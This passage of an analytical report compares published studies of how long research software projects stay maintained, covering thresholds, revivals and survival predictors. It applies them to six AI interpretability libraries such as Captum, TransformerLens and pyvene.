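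In SciCat, code for a particular publication lasted 3.94 years on average, tools for one scientific field 6.52 years, and infrastructure shared between fields 7.44 years. Projects lasted longest in mathematics, at 7.91 years, and shortest in computer science, at 5.74 years.

The optimistic title comes from a comparison with 36,494 non-scientific projects of similar size and age. The scientific projects were about 8 per cent less likely to be abandoned at any given age. This small advantage could reflect a difference between the groups that the matching did not remove.

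Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues (2019), in *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software*, found much shorter lifespans because they set no minimum repository size. They collected about 5,200 GitHub repositories with links to or from research papers and measured each one's lifespan from its first commit to its last.

- In the 1,204 repositories that cited a paper's permanent identifier, mostly from fields such as the life sciences, the median was 15 days. A third lasted less than a day.
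- In the 2,872 repositories mentioned in preprints on arXiv, mostly about AI, the median was eight months.
- In the 1,091 repositories mentioned in papers from the ACM, a computing society, the median was five years.

Many of the papers behind the five-year figure study software that somebody else wrote, so the figure isn't a sign that computer scientists look after their code unusually well. One of them measured the performance of Guava, a set of Java libraries that Google's engineers would have kept working on without the paper.

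These medians are also not adjusted for censoring. Three-quarters of the repositories in the preprint group were still live (with some activity in the past year), so their final lifespans will be longer than those measured.

### Why the rates don't line up

The choice of inactivity threshold alone can greatly change how many projects count as abandoned. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) applied different thresholds to the 18,030 SciCat projects with good enough records. All of them counted as abandoned with a one-month threshold, but only 8,010 (44 per cent) did with a 36-month threshold.

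Size filters matter as much. SciCat includes only projects with at least 300 commits and six months of steady work, so it leaves out those that failed in their first few months. It also excludes projects whose last commit came before November 2018. A project from 2010 could therefore qualify only if it had lasted more than eight years, while one from 2018 could qualify even if it stopped the following spring. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that newer projects had a much higher risk of abandonment, and suggested that open-source culture might have changed. The date filter probably explains at least part of the higher risk.

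In *Ecosystem-Level Determinants of Sustained Activity in Open-Source Projects*, Valiev, Vasilescu and Herbsleb (2018) set no minimum size for the packages they studied. They followed 46,547 PyPI packages that had GitHub repositories and had started between 2012 and the beginning of 2017. Many became dormant early, which the study defined as averaging less than one commit a month over the 12 months before the package's latest commit.

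That definition has an advantage over a rule based on gaps in activity. Some owners return to a dead project after a year or more just to mark it as deprecated, and a gap rule would count this as a revival. But read literally, the definition would miss a package that was actively developed until the day everyone left. pyvene may be an example, since Wu and colleagues published three versions in the ten months before its last known push.

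*Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,278 packages that depend on PyTorch, directly or through other packages. It classes 201 of them as "disengaged", meaning that their newest version no longer required PyTorch. Developers had to publish a new version to make that change, so disengaged packages had been maintained more recently than those that stopped releasing updates, and it would be wrong to read the 201 as a 6 per cent abandonment rate. Where developers gave reasons for dropping PyTorch, the most common were to simplify the package and to make the installation smaller.

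| Study | Sample | When a project counts as stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malviya Thakur and colleagues | 18,247 scientific projects, each with more than 300 commits | No commits for 6 months | 64 per cent stopped |
| Valiev and colleagues | 46,547 PyPI packages of any size | Under one commit a month in the year before the latest | Many stopped early |
| Hasselbring and colleagues | About 5,200 repositories linked to papers | No activity for 12 months | Median lifespans from 15 days to 5 years |
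| Gao and colleagues | 3,278 PyPI packages that need PyTorch | Not measured | 201 no longer required PyTorch |

### Dormant projects that come back

A survival curve treats stopping as final, but projects sometimes revive. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus found later commits in 2,984 (24 per cent) of 12,570 SciCat projects marked as abandoned under the six-month rule. They had students examine 750 of these by hand, and about 13 per cent had never had a real gap.

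Only 28 per cent of the 750 revivals led to sustained work, and 32 per cent faded again. Another 11.5 per cent had new commits only from automated accounts, or had at most five commits before activity stopped again. An auditor who sees a new commit in baukit should check who made it and whether more followed.

The projects that recovered fully had been inactive for a median of three months, compared with six for those that faded again. That is discouraging for pyvene and baukit, which have both been inactive for much longer. But 36 of the 750 projects returned to sustained activity after long gaps, with a median of 16.5 months. The sample included only projects with new commits, so these figures can't show how likely pyvene is to revive.

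The most common identifiable trigger for a revival was technical, such as a dependency change that forced somebody to update the code. The move to Transformers 5 might revive pyvene in this way.

The students also looked for reasons the projects had gone quiet. In just over half the cases with a real gap, the repository didn't contain enough evidence to tell. Among the rest, 156 had reached a stable release or other milestone, 91 had lost a maintainer, and 29 had finished a paper or thesis. This gives some support to the idea that a silent library may be finished. But a graduation, unlike a release, usually leaves no obvious mark in the repository, so some of the unexplained gaps may well have begun when a student maintainer left.

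### The fairest comparisons

The SciCat group of tools for one scientific field is the best match for packaged libraries. Like TransformerLens or nnsight, these tools have several authors and a long history of commits, and other researchers reuse them. Five of the six libraries are on PyPI, so the PyPI sample of Valiev and colleagues is closer in that respect, but it mixes research tools with thousands of small packages written for other purposes.

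An auditor would have to apply the SciCat filters and the six-month rule to her own list to make the comparison fair. Captum passes easily, with well over 1,000 commits, but baukit might not, because it may have too few commits or authors. She would also have to compare libraries at the same age. The SciCat tools lasted 6.52 years on average, and of the six libraries only Captum is about that old. Even if the other five all stopped next year, she would need to read the SciCat curve at two, three and four years to see how their early survival compared.

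SciCat has a group for code tied to a publication, but that group's average of nearly four years would be a very misleading comparison for one-paper repositories. Malviya Thakur and colleagues checked 227,820 repositories from Papers with Code, a catalogue of machine-learning papers and their code, and only 8,547 met their size and activity conditions. The other 96 per cent are the small repositories an auditor would want to know about.

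The preprint group of Hasselbring and colleagues is the fairest available comparison for interpretability libraries. Most of it concerns AI, it includes small repositories, and an auditor can build the same kind of sample by following links from papers. However, some papers mention repositories that were used in the research but not created for it, which adds large, long-lived projects to the group. The data are from 2019, before most interpretability libraries existed.

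The 75 per cent share of live repositories in that group is weaker evidence of maintenance than it seems, because in a fast-growing field a high share may mainly reflect how new the repositories are. Suppose researchers publish 100 repositories in one year, 200 in the next and 400 in the third, and nobody updates any of them after publication. At the end of the third year, 400 of the 700 repositories, or 57 per cent, still count as live because they were published within the past 12 months.

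There seems to be no published survival study of repositories released with machine-learning papers, and the closest studies measure other things. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), a study of what language-processing researchers release with their papers, notes that some of the tools seem to have fallen out of maintenance, but gives no rate. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that 306 of 309 repositories published with software-engineering papers were still available. Most of them held scripts and data for repeating a study, and such a repository can stay online long after anyone last ran its code.

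An auditor could fill this gap with a fairly small study, by taking a random sample of interpretability papers from 2023 and recording whether each repository had any commit more than 12 months after its paper appeared. Every repository would have the same amount of time, and the growth of the field wouldn't affect the result.

### Predictors of survival, checked against the six

Malviya Thakur et al. and Valiev et al. both used a Cox model, which estimates a hazard ratio, the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the risk of stopping when other measured characteristics are held fixed. In SciCat, infrastructure had a hazard ratio of 0.55 compared with code for a single publication. If the publication code had a 10 per cent chance of stopping over some period, otherwise similar infrastructure would have a chance of between 5 and 6 per cent.

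When Malviya Thakur and colleagues repeated their analysis with thresholds of up to 24 months, the directions of these effects stayed the same. So the predictors may apply to interpretability libraries better than the abandonment rates do.

| Predictor | Published result | Libraries that fit | Libraries that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream dependents | Lower risk in SciCat (0.78) and in older PyPI packages (0.89) | Captum, TransformerLens, nnsight | pyvene |
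| Organization's GitHub account | Lower risk on PyPI (0.77) | Captum, TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens, baukit | pyvene |
| University involvement | Lower risk on PyPI (0.75) | nnsight | pyvene, baukit |
| Academic core author | Slightly higher risk in SciCat (1.08) | pyvene, baukit | nnsight |
| Company involvement | Higher risk on PyPI (1.15) | None | Captum |
| Major releases | Longer survival | TransformerLens, SAELens, pyvene, baukit | Captum, nnsight |

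The PyPI figures in the table cover only packages that survived their first six months. During those months, packages with dependents were more likely to go dormant than those without. Even later, the effect may run in both directions, since developers prefer to depend on maintained packages. Dependents are also rare. Gao and colleagues found that only 429 of the 3,278 packages in the PyTorch group, or 13 per cent, had any. Pyvene is doing well by that standard, because pyreft depends on it.

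Being hosted on an organization's account may likewise be a result of a library's success as well as a cause. TransformerLens and SAELens moved to such accounts only after people had begun to rely on them, while baukit stayed on Bau's account.

The two studies reached different conclusions about universities, perhaps because their comparison groups differed. SciCat contains only scientific projects, so its non-academic authors are often engineers at national laboratories or companies, while those on PyPI are frequently hobbyists. The researchers also measured academic involvement differently. Malviya Thakur and colleagues looked for any core author with a .edu email address, which misses most universities outside the United States, while Valiev and colleagues checked whether more than a tenth of commits came from university addresses.

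Three of the six libraries come from universities, including both silent ones. This is weak support for the SciCat result, because two libraries picked at random from the six would both come from universities one time in five.

Captum is the clearest exception to the finding about companies, since it depends heavily on Meta and is the oldest of the six libraries. One possible reason is that the PyPI sample includes many packages that a company released once and then forgot, while Meta develops PyTorch and has its own reasons to maintain a library for explaining PyTorch models. The nnsight team has public funding, but that alone doesn't mean the SciCat finding that government involvement lowers the risk applies to it, because the researchers measured involvement by .gov addresses among the core authors.

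*Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) linked major releases, large teams and frequent revisions to project survival. Captum has lasted for more than six years without reaching version 1.0, and nnsight hasn't reached it either, while SAELens is on version 6. Because developers number their releases so differently, major releases are probably not very informative about the survival of interpretability libraries.

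Both main studies strongly support team size as a predictor of survival, but it is hard to apply here. TransformerLens looks low-risk if we count contributors and high-risk if we count maintainers. In November 2024, pyvene had 20 contributors, an organization's account, university backing and a package that depended on it. A forecast based on the PyPI results would have been favorable that month, but pyvene's last known push came ten months later.
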